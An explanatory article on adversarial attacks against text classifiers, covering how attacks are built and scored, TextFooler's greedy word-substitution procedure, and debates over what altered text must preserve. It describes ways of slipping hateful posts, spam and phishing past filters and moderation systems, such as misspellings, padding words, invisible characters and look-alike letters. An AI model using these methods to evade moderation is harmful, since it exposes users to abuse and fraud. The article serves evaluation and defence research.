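# Adversarial text attacks: balancing success rate, text quality and the share of text manipulated

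## What an attack on text does and how it is scored

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into fixed categories, such as spam or legitimate, favourable review or unfavourable, and written by a person or by a machine. Most current classifiers are machine-learning models, which pick up statistical regularities from labelled examples. Some of those regularities have little to do with what a person would look at. An adversarial text attack exploits this difference by altering a document that the classifier gets right, often by only a few words or characters, until the classifier gets it wrong but a human reader would still put it in the original category. The classifier under attack is called the victim model. An adversarial example is an altered text that makes the victim model err and meets the attack's conditions on alterations.

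*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced an open-source library of text attacks, gives a short example. A sentiment classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When "Spotless" replaces "Perfect", the same classifier rates the sentence as negative with 100% confidence.

Products in daily use have the same weakness. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent spam from a newly registered SIM card to phones running filtering apps. They also tested commercial spam-detection services and downloadable models. Every system missed more than 5% of the spam, and all were vulnerable to altered messages.

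The idea of an adversarial example came to text from image recognition. In the standard illustration, which appears in TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* (NLP is natural language processing), a little carefully chosen noise is added to the pixels of a photograph of a pig. An image classifier then confidently labels the pig an airliner, although the two pictures look identical to a person. Changes to text can't be hidden in this way because two different sequences of words are never indistinguishable, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. A single changed word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) accepts plainly visible changes only where the purpose is to strengthen the model against attack.

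Readers can see any change to a text except some changes to its encoding. An attacker can insert characters that do not print, or replace a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet, so that the screen shows much the same message while the model receives different symbols. Salman and colleagues checked that the encoding changes they used survive delivery over real phone networks. For all other changes, the tester has to decide how much a text can be altered and still count as "the same text".

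### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues describe every attack on text as a combination of four parts. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) organizes its survey of the field around the same four.

The goal defines what counts as success. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label. When there are only two labels, the two goals are the same. Transformations are the changes the attack is allowed to make, such as swapping letters, replacing a word with a synonym or inserting a phrase. Constraints are conditions the altered text must meet, such as a minimum similarity to the original. The search method determines which transformations to try and in what order.

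Whether an altered sentence counts as an adversarial example depends on the constraints, as a case discussed by Roth and colleagues shows. An attack on an English-to-German translation system aimed to make the temperature "22C" appear in the output. It succeeded by changing "Save me it's over 100F" to "Save me it's over 102F". If the only condition is that the sentence should not look suspicious, this is an adversarial example. If the meaning has to stay the same, it isn't one, because the temperature in the sentence has changed.

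The permitted alterations and the constraints together define the search space, the set of altered texts that the attack may use. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) calculate that a text of W words with T possible substitutes for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. Each word can stay as it is or be replaced by any of its T substitutes, and the 1 subtracted is the original text. A 20-word review with 50 substitutes per word has about 10^34 versions. No attack can try them all, so every search method tries only some, and the work it does is measured by the number of queries, which are requests to the victim for a prediction.

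An attack's success seems to depend more on its search space than on its search method, judging by figures from Yoo and colleagues. They attacked a classifier of Yelp reviews built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and a common target in this literature. One simple search method succeeded on 33.7% of reviews in one search space and on 91.9% in another, which drew its synonyms from a different dictionary and left out one of the similarity checks. Within the first search space, the success rates of ten search methods ranged only from 29.9% to 47.2%, and the most successful method needed over 20,000 queries per review, compared with 189 for the simple one. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks as they stand, since each has its own constraints.

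### A greedy substitution attack, step by step

TextFooler, the attack behind the "spotless" example, is a useful one to examine in detail because many later attacks keep its outline. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it for an attacker who can only submit texts to the victim model and read the predicted label and its confidence score. It attacks a single review as follows.

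1. Rank the words by influence. The attack deletes each word in turn and queries the victim with what remains. The further the score for the correct label falls, the more influential the word. Words such as "the" and "when" then leave the list, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.
2. Propose synonyms for the most influential word. The attack looks up as many as 50 near neighbours in a set of word vectors, which are numerical representations arranged so that synonyms lie close together.
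3. Discard the candidates that break a constraint. A substitute must be the same part of speech as the word it replaces, and the sentence containing it must score above a minimum on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.
4. Query the victim with each candidate that is left. If any of them flips the label, the attack keeps the one that leaves the sentence closest to the original, and stops.
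5. If none does, keep the substitute that lowers the victim's confidence in the correct label the most, and return to step 2 with the next word on the list. When the list runs out and the label still stands, the attack has failed on this review.

One sentence in the film data read "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". These changes flipped the prediction from negative to positive, though a reader would still take the sentence as criticism.

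The method is greedy, meaning it takes the best option at each step and never goes back. That keeps the number of queries low. Against BERT it needed 166 queries on average for film reviews of about 20 words, and 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words. Most of the attack's effect depends on the ranking in step 1. When Jin and colleagues replaced randomly chosen words instead, and kept the share of changed words the same, BERT still classified 68.3% of the short film reviews correctly, compared with 11.5% under the full attack.

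Greedy search can also change more words than it needs to, because a word swapped early may be unnecessary once later swaps have flipped the label. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which attacks detectors of machine-written text, therefore adds a pruning stage. After the label flips, the attack restores the original words one at a time and keeps each restored word if the detector is still fooled.

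According to the written description of step 3 in TextFooler, the attack compares the candidate sentence with the original. In the published pseudocode, it compares the candidate with the text as altered so far, so small departures from the original could add up to a large one without any single step failing the check.

### Four rates

Reports of such attacks use several percentages that sound alike. They differ mainly in what they divide by.

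| Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example | texts attacked, usually those the victim first classified correctly |
| After-attack accuracy | texts the victim still classifies correctly once every successful alteration is in place | all test texts |
| Perturbation rate | words (or tokens) that the attack changed | words in one document |
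| Manipulation rate | documents that someone has altered to deceive the model | documents reaching the model |

The first two rest on the same counts. In a run that TextAttack's documentation works through, the victim classified 157 of 200 film reviews correctly. The attack left the other 43 alone, since the victim had already failed on them, and flipped 128 of the 157. The success rate is 128/157, or 81.5%. The victim held out on 29 reviews, so after-attack accuracy is 29/200, or 14.5%. In general,

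after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

and a reader who has any two of these numbers can work out the third.

That only holds if the author divides by the number of texts first classified correctly, and some do not. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021), a study with image data, defines the success rate as one minus the accuracy under attack, which also counts inputs the model already got wrong as successes. On the film-review run, this definition would give 85.5%. The difference between the two definitions is small here but grows as the victim's original accuracy falls, so the denominator is the first thing to check in a success rate against a mediocre classifier.

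The perturbation rate is the share of words an attack changes within a document. TextFooler changed three of the twelve words in the sentence about contrived situations, a perturbation rate of 25%. Published figures are usually averages over many texts, and they vary a good deal with text length. Against BERT, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words in short film reviews and 6.1% in long ones.

The manipulation rate is the share of documents in a stream that an adversary has altered, while the perturbation rate is the share of words changed within a text. Both can be called "fraction manipulated", but they measure different things. Suppose that 1,000 reviews of 100 words each arrive in a day. Changing 5% of the words in every review puts all 1,000 classifications at risk, while rewriting every word of 5% of the reviews puts only 50 at risk, although both alter 5,000 words. A tester can cap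 the perturbation rate with a constraint and measure it exactly afterwards. The manipulation rate can't be measured by running an attack, because it depends on how many people have a reason to cheat. Most studies don't address it, and Samsinger and colleagues complain that evaluations assume an adversary has altered either every input or none.

### One attack on 1,000 reviews

In a hypothetical example, a victim model classifies 900 of 1,000 test reviews correctly, and an attack on those 900 makes the model misclassify 720. The attack's success rate is 720/900, or 80%. The model still classifies 180 of the 1,000 reviews correctly, so its after-attack accuracy is 18%, down from 90%.

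Suppose people read the 720 altered reviews and find that 30% of them, or 216, no longer deserve their old label. In each of these, the attack has turned a favourable review into one that a person would also call unfavourable or could read either way. These texts lack validity, the property that people still give an altered text the original's correct label, so the victim's changed answer on them is hardly an error. That leaves 504 valid successes out of 900, or 56%.

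The 30% is invented but plausible. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had 378 people label reviews that nine word-substitution attacks had altered. The participants disagreed with the original label 28% of the time. They also disagreed with it on 11% of the untouched reviews, so the alterations account for only part of the figure. Disagreement ranged from 12.5% for the best attack to about 45% for the two worst, which would put the valid success rate in the invented example between 70% and 44%. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked whether the alterations preserve meaning, which is a stricter requirement than preserving the label. They concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed do not preserve meaning.

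Finally, the classifier could be used on a site where 5% of incoming reviews come from someone running this attack. It is right on 90% of the ordinary reviews and 18% of the attacked ones, so its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 18% = 86.4%, a loss of 3.6 points. This counts all 720 flips as errors, valid or not, and assumes that the attacked reviews are an ordinary mix of reviews. Real attackers are more selective. Li and colleagues assume that an adversary disguises machine-written text but not human writing, and a spammer likewise has no reason to alter legitimate mail.

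So the same 720 flips can be reported as 80% success, 56% success or 86.4% accuracy, all arithmetically correct. The second figure requires a judgement about what the altered texts still mean to a reader, and the third requires an estimate of how many people will attack, neither of which the attack software provides.

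## Decide what the altered text has to preserve

Someone who misspells an insult to get it past a filter loses little, because the target can still read it. In a phishing email that poses as a message from a bank or an employer, a similar misspelling makes the recipient suspicious. How much damage a tester should tolerate depends on who reads the text after the model has judged it and what the attacker needs that reader to believe. The tester has to work out both before choosing a measure or threshold, because they determine which defects disqualify an altered text.

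### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues sort the conditions on altered text into four kinds. For each kind, they show a violation by altering the opening line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- Semantics: the altered text must keep the meaning of the original. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" does not.
- Grammaticality: the alteration must not make the grammar worse, as "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" does.
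- Overlap: the two texts must share most of their characters. A common measure is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which counts the single characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" is a long way from the original.
- Non-suspicion: the text must look as though nobody has tampered with it. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but the first recorded use of "gonna" dates from 1806, so a reader may suspect a change.

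An attack may meet only some of these requirements. In Morris and colleagues' classification, attacks that misspell words sacrifice grammaticality but keep the overlap with the original text high. Attacks that paraphrase whole sentences allow low overlap and are designed to meet the other three requirements.

Non-suspicion is a weaker requirement than the imperceptibility researchers expect of altered images. Readers of a text usually see only the altered version, so it just has to pass for something a person would write in that setting. A sentence that looks normal in a kindergarten child's homework could look odd in an academic paper. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, add that suspicion comes in degrees. In one of their film reviews, an attack changed "graced" to "gaced", which a reader could take for a typing error. TextFooler's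 version of the same review changed "american teen comedies" to "usa childish comedies", which is much harder to explain as a mistake.

Testers usually impose the semantics constraint because a text that keeps its meaning should also keep its correct label. Morris and colleagues point out an exception, a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label, and the classifier would then be right to change its answer. The same problem can arise wherever the label depends on style or period.

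The label can also stay the same when the meaning changes. A review altered to praise the photography instead of the acting is still favourable. In security tasks, only part of the meaning matters to the attacker. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) calls this part the adversarial meaning. It is the abuse in a toxic post, the illegal or time-wasting offer in spam, and the confidential fact in a leaked document. An attacker can rewrite everything else, so a tester who requires the whole text to keep its meaning will reject some attacks that would work in practice. A tester who checks only general similarity may accept a text that has lost the phrase the attacker needed.

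### What real attackers are free to do

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examines what limits attackers face outside the laboratory. It deals mainly with images, but its categories also apply to text, and Morris and colleagues based their four kinds of constraint on them.

Under the tightest rule, the attacker receives a random example and can change it only in ways that no person could detect. A looser rule permits any change that preserves the example's content. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to escape copyright detection, since the audience only wants to watch the fight. Other attackers have no original to preserve. A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement. A person banned from a building with a camera and security guards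 can wear any disguise that looks like a real face. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show it anything.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a compelling case of a real product or service where an attacker would need an undetectable change, and found none. Subtlety can help, for example by making an attack easier to deny or delaying its discovery, but an attacker who can't make a subtle change can make a cruder one or start from a different example. Well over fifty papers on defences had nevertheless assumed that attackers were restricted to undetectable changes, or close to it. A common motivating example was a stop sign altered so slightly that only a self-driving car would misread it, though Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal could knock the sign over instead.

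Some attackers don't need to alter anything, because they can submit ordinary examples until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. More than one in twenty unaltered spam messages got past the SMS filters that Salman and colleagues tested.

The argument against the tightest rule rests on a failure to find examples, and Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that one might turn up. The argument is even stronger for text, where almost every change of wording is visible. It also weakens the security case for overlap constraints, which assume that the attacker starts from an existing text. A spammer can write a message from scratch, so a test that makes only small edits to existing messages can miss attacks that are easier to carry out.

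### The dispute over imperceptibility

Many researchers still ask for changes that people will not notice. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls imperceptibility necessary and uses automatic measures to enforce it, because human judgements are slow and expensive. For text, *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes visual imperceptibility, where the altered text looks much the same, from semantic imperceptibility, where it means the same.

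Chen and colleagues want security research to stop requiring small changes to the text. A person posting abuse wants to get past the filter and be understood, and neither aim requires a small change. They therefore give first priority to fooling the detector, preserving the adversarial meaning and using few queries, and would give up small changes, fluency and grammar where these conflict with those priorities. They also object that most published attacks use the victim model's confidence scores, although a user of a real platform learns only whether the post appeared.

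To test this view, they assembled Advbench, ten datasets covering misinformation, fake reviews, toxic posts, spam and sensitive information. They ran several published attacks on BERT, giving each attack access only to the model's decisions. They compared these with ROCKET, a simple attack of their own that imitates tricks people use online. It adds harmless words to a message and misspells others until the filter lets it through. The results below are for tweets containing hateful or offensive language. BERT-Attack replaces words with suggestions from a language model, and DeepWordBug, shown here in its heavier setting, misspells words. Three annotators scored validity from 0 (no adversarial meaning left) to 2 (fully preserved), on samples from this dataset and another of toxic comments.

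| Attack | Success rate | Queries per text | Validity (0–2) | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78.5 | 0.87 | 10.8 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139.1 | 0.35 | 22.1 |
| DeepWordBug | 85.4% | 21.7 | 1.03 | 19.0 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 18.5 | 1.98 | 1,083.4 |

ROCKET changed the tweets by far the most but left the abuse almost fully intact, while BERT-Attack changed about 22 characters and usually destroyed the abuse. This is good evidence that closeness to the original is a poor measure of what this kind of attacker needs. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a synonym attack went wrong by replacing "toaster" with "wassailer" in an offensive sentence. The cruder method instead put a space inside the swear word and added "peace peace peace" at the end.

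The tests are weaker evidence that DeepWordBug, the crude attack, is more dangerous. It succeeded more often on these tweets, but TextFooler was at a disadvantage because it was built to use confidence scores, which the test withheld. On the two email spam datasets, no attack succeeded on more than 6.5% of messages. The tests also used only one victim model, BERT.

ROCKET's edit distance is also high enough to push a tweet past the platform's length limit, a problem that Chen and colleagues do not discuss. For toxic posts, the attack was set to append 180 copies of the word "peace" to tweets that averaged about 14 words. That adds over 1,000 characters, and an ordinary tweet can hold 280. A rule against repetition would also stop many of these posts. Even an attacker who doesn't care how the text looks has to keep within the platform's limits, so a realistic test should enforce them.

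Dropping imperceptibility also changes how effective a defence appears. Chen and colleagues tested one that detects substituted words by comparing word frequencies. On the tweets, it flagged 86% of TextFooler's successful examples, 30% of ROCKET's and 1.4% of DeepWordBug's. Anyone who tested it only on synonym swaps would have overestimated how well it detects misspellings.

Dyrmishi and colleagues take the opposing position for systems that people interact with. People read fake news, hate speech, spam and phishing messages, so the researchers argue that an altered text must be valid and must also be natural, meaning that readers think a person wrote it. They do not consider a text a relevant threat if it fails either test. Participants in their survey thought a computer had written most of the altered reviews.

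Dyrmishi's blog post *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks* (2025) illustrates naturalness with two lottery messages. "You have win the lottery. Click here claim your prize" might get past a filter, but most recipients would hesitate to trust it. The worrying version is "You have won the lottery. Click this link to get your money." Dyrmishi adds that the survey predates the surge in large language models, which can write fluent, much less suspicious text. Its results therefore apply more to the older word-swapping attacks than to what an attacker can produce now.

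Both positions require validity, so an attack that turns a hateful message into a friendly one fails under either. They disagree about naturalness, but each side concedes something. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news get a better response when they read fluently, and Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the use case and the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

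The cases differ in whether the attacker gains when the reader believes the text is genuine. Tonni and colleagues say this matters for phishing, because standard security advice tells people to look for errors, and for fake reviews, because they are useless if customers dismiss them as computer-generated. A person who posts abuse gains much less, since an obviously doctored message can still hurt the target.

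Recent work on moderation supports Chen and colleagues on this last case. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with an ordinary account who needs to fool only the automated moderator, while readers still recognise the harmful message. They altered the text's visual presentation and tested thirteen moderation systems, including commercial services. The attack used only three queries to a detector. More than 86% of the harmful content remained recognisable to people, while the systems detected less than 1% of it. The attack doesn't hide the alterations, but Yang and colleagues did ask people whether they recognised the message, which is the validity check that both sides of the dispute want.

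A human moderator who understands an abusive post can remove it however natural it sounds. The attacker therefore mainly needs to keep the post out of the moderator's queue, although Dyrmishi argues that offensive language which looks altered will not convince moderators. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes a website where a second program looks for signs of adversarial alteration and sends the posts it flags to a moderator. On such a site, the text has to look unaltered to that program, even if its intended readers don't care.

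Evaluation practice has changed less than the argument about what an attack should preserve. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which describes an attack that sends no queries to the victim, uses four of the tasks in Advbench but still grades the altered texts on similarity to the original, fluency and added grammatical errors. Chen and colleagues rank these measures of quality second, and validity is not one of them.

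### Five scenarios

The table shows how the four kinds of constraint apply to five attackers. "Meaning" covers only the part of the text that the attacker needs to get across.

| Scenario | What the attacker needs from the reader | Meaning | Grammar | Overlap | Non-suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | trust in the sender | binds | binds | can be dropped | binds |
| Hateful post | recognition of the abuse | binds | can be dropped | can be dropped | can be dropped, unless a program screens for alterations |
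| Spam | interest in the offer | binds | helps, but can be traded away | can be dropped | helps, but can be traded away |
| Plagiarised essay | belief that the student wrote it | binds | binds | can be dropped, and works against the attacker | binds |
| File shared with willing readers | nothing, since they are accomplices | binds for the whole work | can be dropped if the text stays readable | can be dropped | can be dropped |

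The last two cases come from Morris and colleagues. The plagiarist has to fool a program and then a marker, so the essay must stay grammatical. It must also sound like the student's own work, since a synonym that suits a published paper could give away a first-year undergraduate. Here the attacker wants as little overlap with the source as possible, because a plagiarism checker looks for resemblance to existing work. Scoring essays by their closeness to the source would therefore favour the ones most likely to be caught.

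The shared file is an illegally distributed PDF of a book. People who download it know that someone has altered it to escape detection, and they don't mind as long as they can read it. But the alterations have to preserve more of the original meaning than a spammer's do, because a spammer can switch to a different sales pitch, while these readers want that particular book with every chapter intact.

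Because different threats call for different criteria, Dyrmishi and colleagues ask researchers to name the system and the assumptions behind a test and to use them to justify their quality criteria. For the hateful post, a researcher could write, "The attacker has an ordinary account, sees only whether a post appears, and succeeds if readers recognise the abuse." The tester would then measure whether people recognise the abuse, limit the attack to the platform's yes-or-no decisions, and not require correct grammar for success.

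### When there is no attacker

The table applies when someone wants to deceive the model. Chen and colleagues distinguish this security purpose from three others: evaluating how a model copes with unfamiliar input, explaining its decisions, and producing extra training data. They argue that researchers have often claimed to reveal security problems but run tests suited to one of the other purposes, typically using film reviews and similar material.

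A robustness test checks whether the model handles the different ways ordinary people might phrase the same thing. The label must stay correct, and the text should resemble what real users write, including their usual typing errors. Overlap becomes useful again, because if only one word differs between two versions, the tester knows which change caused the mistake. Because the model's owner is running the test, the number of queries matters little and the tester can inspect the model's internal workings. TextFooler's results on film reviews are better evidence of this kind of robustness than of how well a spam filter or a moderation system withstands attack. Gilmer and colleagues, despite their criticism, also see good reasons unrelated to security for studying small changes.

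Chen and colleagues want small changes and high quality in training data, while *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* tolerates visible errors there. In either case, the original label must still be correct for the altered text, since a mislabelled example teaches the model a mistake. *TaeBench* (2024) presents a collection of altered toxic texts selected for quality and reports that training on them made toxicity detectors more resistant to unseen attacks.

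## Measure the quality of the altered text

Testers mostly score the quality of altered text automatically with five measures: the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, BERTScore, the change in perplexity, the number of errors a grammar checker finds, and edit distance. Each measure misses some flaws because of how it works. An attack makes this worse because it tries many altered versions of a text and keeps one that passes the check.

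### Similarity in meaning

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a sentence into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare an original S with an altered version S*, the tester computes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings e and e*:

Sim(S, S*) = (e · e*) / (‖e‖ × ‖e*‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. TextFooler computes this score with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) and sets a minimum for it to keep the altered text similar in meaning to the original.

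*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) gives an example of the check failing. The table shows two one-word changes to "This movie is so good", with their scores from USE and the paper's own encoder, the Semantics-Preserving-Encoder (SPE), and their edit distance in the last column.

| Change | USE similarity | SPE similarity | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
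| "good" becomes "bad" | 0.90 | 0.63 | 3 |
| "good" becomes "tasty" | 0.89 | 0.95 | 5 |

The sentence that means the opposite is closer to the original than the one that is still a compliment, as measured by both USE and edit distance. SPE ranks the two correctly, although it also gives a score of 0.95 to a sentence that few people would write about a film.

Herel and colleagues say encoders such as USE give "good" and "bad" similar embeddings because of how they are trained. Much of the training consists of predicting a word or sentence from its surroundings, and the two words appear in the same surroundings.

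The problem extends beyond one sentence. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) compared synonyms that fit a word's sense, synonyms of a different sense (which might turn "a bright student" into "a luminous student") and antonyms. Similarity scores after antonym swaps were close to those after synonym swaps, and the two kinds of synonym scored equally well. Attacks often set the similarity threshold at about 0.85 or lower, but no threshold can separate valid swaps from invalid ones if both get the same scores.

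BERTScore compares the words of the two texts using the language model BERT, which gives each word an embedding that depends on the sentence around it. BERTScore pairs each word of the altered text with the most similar word in the original and averages the similarities to get the precision. To get the recall, it pairs each word of the original with the most similar word in the altered text and averages again. The usual score is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

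Most words in an altered text are unchanged, so they match words in the original almost perfectly. If 19 words out of 20 match at 1.0 and the substitute matches at only 0.7, the average is still 0.985. Real scores also fall in a narrow range. When Tonni and colleagues scored film reviews altered by four attacks, ranging from misspellings to substitutions by a language model, every attack averaged between 0.984 and 0.986.

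### An encoder trained on labels

SPE learns from labelled data instead. Herel and colleagues trained more than 40 small classifiers on tasks such as recognising emotions, rating reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They kept the seven that worked best together on 400 sentence pairs that people had already judged. Each classifier produces an embedding of a sentence, and SPE averages the seven. A classifier that separates favourable reviews from unfavourable ones has to distinguish "good" from "bad", and its embeddings reflect that difference.

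To test the encoder, they ran TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each of four datasets, using USE, BERTScore and SPE in turn as the meaning check. Five annotators with native or near-native English then rated 100 successful examples from each combination of dataset and meaning check on a scale from 1 to 4. An example counted as keeping its meaning if its average rating was at least 2.5. The table shows the success rate before and after this human check.

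| Dataset | With USE | With BERTScore | With SPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% → 20.4% | 64.2% → 18.6% | 68.3% → 30.7% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% → 27.0% | 65.8% → 37.5% | 65.6% → 45.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 96.4% → 41.5% | 92.7% → 38.9% | 89.0% → 61.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% → 7.2% | 89.8% → 7.2% | 87.4% → 36.7% |

On Yelp, human readers found that more than nine in ten of the successful attacks that passed the USE or BERTScore check had changed the text's meaning. SPE did better on all four datasets, but more than half of the successes that passed its check on the offensive tweets and the Yelp reviews also failed the human check. Herel and colleagues call SPE's drop minimal, which these figures don't support.

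Two of the four tests also used the kinds of text on which the seven classifiers had been trained, Yelp reviews and film reviews labelled for sentiment. SPE filters out reversed opinions better than USE does. It is unclear whether SPE would detect a changed price or date in a scam message, so a tester would have to try it on such examples.

### Fluency, grammar and edit distance

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of N words,

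perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability the model gives to each word after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely words at every step. Testers compare the perplexity before and after the attack and treat a large rise as a sign of damaged fluency.

Perplexity averages over all the words in a text, so the same damage raises it less in a longer text. Suppose every word of a ten-word text has a probability of 1 in 50, and an attack replaces one of them with a word whose probability is 1 in 5,000. If the other probabilities stay the same, perplexity rises from 50 to about 79. In a 100-word text, the same swap raises it only to about 52. A fixed limit on the rise therefore allows more damage in long texts than in short ones. Perplexity also rises when a writer uses a rare word correctly, and it hardly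 changes when an attack reverses the meaning with a phrase that is about as common, such as "so bad" for "so good". Perplexities from different language models are not comparable.

A grammar checker such as LanguageTool lists the places where a text breaks its rules. The tester runs it on both versions and subtracts the original's error count from the altered text's, because the original may also contain errors. The checker misses errors that its rules don't cover. When Dyrmishi and colleagues ran LanguageTool on altered reviews, it found errors in 17.7% of them, while people who compared altered reviews with the originals said the attack had added errors to 40.6%. The first figure counts any error, including those already in the original, so the gap would probably be wider if both figures counted only new errors.

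Edit distance is exact and needs no model. A program finds it by filling in a grid in which each cell holds the fewest edits that turn the beginning of one text into the beginning of the other. Edit distance does not measure changes in meaning. "We will not refund you" and "We will now refund you" are one edit apart, while replacing "film" with "movie" takes five.

### How 378 readers judged nine attacks

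Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 378 adults to study how readers perceive altered texts. The developers of most attacks had asked fewer than ten people, and usually only about their own attack. Dyrmishi's team found 178 participants through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and the rest through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Of the 378, 136 were native or bilingual speakers of English, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited working proficiency.

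The texts came from three sentiment datasets: IMDB film reviews, Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and Yelp reviews. Nine word-substitution attacks with their default settings produced 25,283 successful examples against classifiers trained on these datasets. The survey used 3,168 of them, none longer than 50 words.

The questionnaire had three parts. Participants first read five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time. For each, they chose a positive or negative label, judged the grammar, rated how clear the meaning was, and said whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed. They then read four new altered reviews, were told how many words had been changed in each, and had to pick out that many. Finally, they saw the same four reviews next to the originals and said whether the alterations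 had added grammatical errors and preserved the meaning.

Participants gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. They suspected a computer had changed 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the unaltered ones. The results varied widely between attacks.

| Attack | Correct label | Suspected | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
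| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.7 |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | – |

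For IGA, Kuleshov, TextFooler and FGA, the share of correct labels was not significantly below that for unaltered reviews. BAE and CLARE take their substitutes from a language model that fills gaps with words that fit the context but may not mean the same as the originals. With two possible labels, a rate of 55.4% is little better than guessing. Yet people suspected reviews altered by these two attacks less often than those altered by most of the others. TextFooler's reviews, by contrast, usually kept their label but looked altered. A tester who measures only label preservation or only suspicion can therefore pick the wrong attack.

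FGA looks best overall, but the comparison favours it. FGA and IGA could change at most 20% of the words in a review, while the survey included texts from the other attacks with up to 40% of the words changed.

The more words an attack had changed, the more often people suspected the text, the less clear they found it and the less of the original meaning they thought it kept. The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether they gave the correct label or on the share of changed words they could find. They found 45.3% in reviews they suspected and 52.4% when they knew how many to look for. The label probably depends more on which words are changed than on how many, since one badly chosen word can reverse a short review. Even an attack that changes few words therefore still needs a check on the label.

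The averages also depend on which texts people saw. Dyrmishi and colleagues aimed for an even spread of perturbation rates, but their published counts show that about 27% of the judgements in the first part of the questionnaire concerned reviews with 35% to 40% of their words changed. In its developers' own tests, TextFooler changed an average of only 16.7% of the words in short film reviews, so the 60.3% for suspicion may be too high for attacks as people normally run them. The 71.9% for labels is less affected, because perturbation size made no difference there.

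Readers became suspicious mainly when a text was unclear. They suspected 86.8% of the altered reviews they rated "not clear" and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". Dyrmishi and colleagues were surprised to find that readers noticed grammatical errors more often in texts they thought a human had written. That result may be a coding mistake. Readers were asked whether the text *respects* grammar rules, so "yes" meant that there were no errors, and the results make more sense if someone counted "yes" as "has errors". CLARE had the most errors in the first part of the survey and the fewest added errors in the third, while BERT-Attack had the fewest in the first part and the most in the third. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between errors in the first part and added errors in the third is about −0.9. The two parts used different texts, which could explain some of the difference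 but is unlikely to explain such a consistent reversal. The 40.6% figure for added errors comes from a separate question, so this possible mistake does not affect it.

All the texts were short English reviews, and all the attacks replaced words. Readers of a longer document may overlook changes that stand out in a 50-word text. Proficiency in English made no difference to the labels, which is useful for anyone who can't recruit native speakers. However, people with professional proficiency were the best at spotting altered texts.

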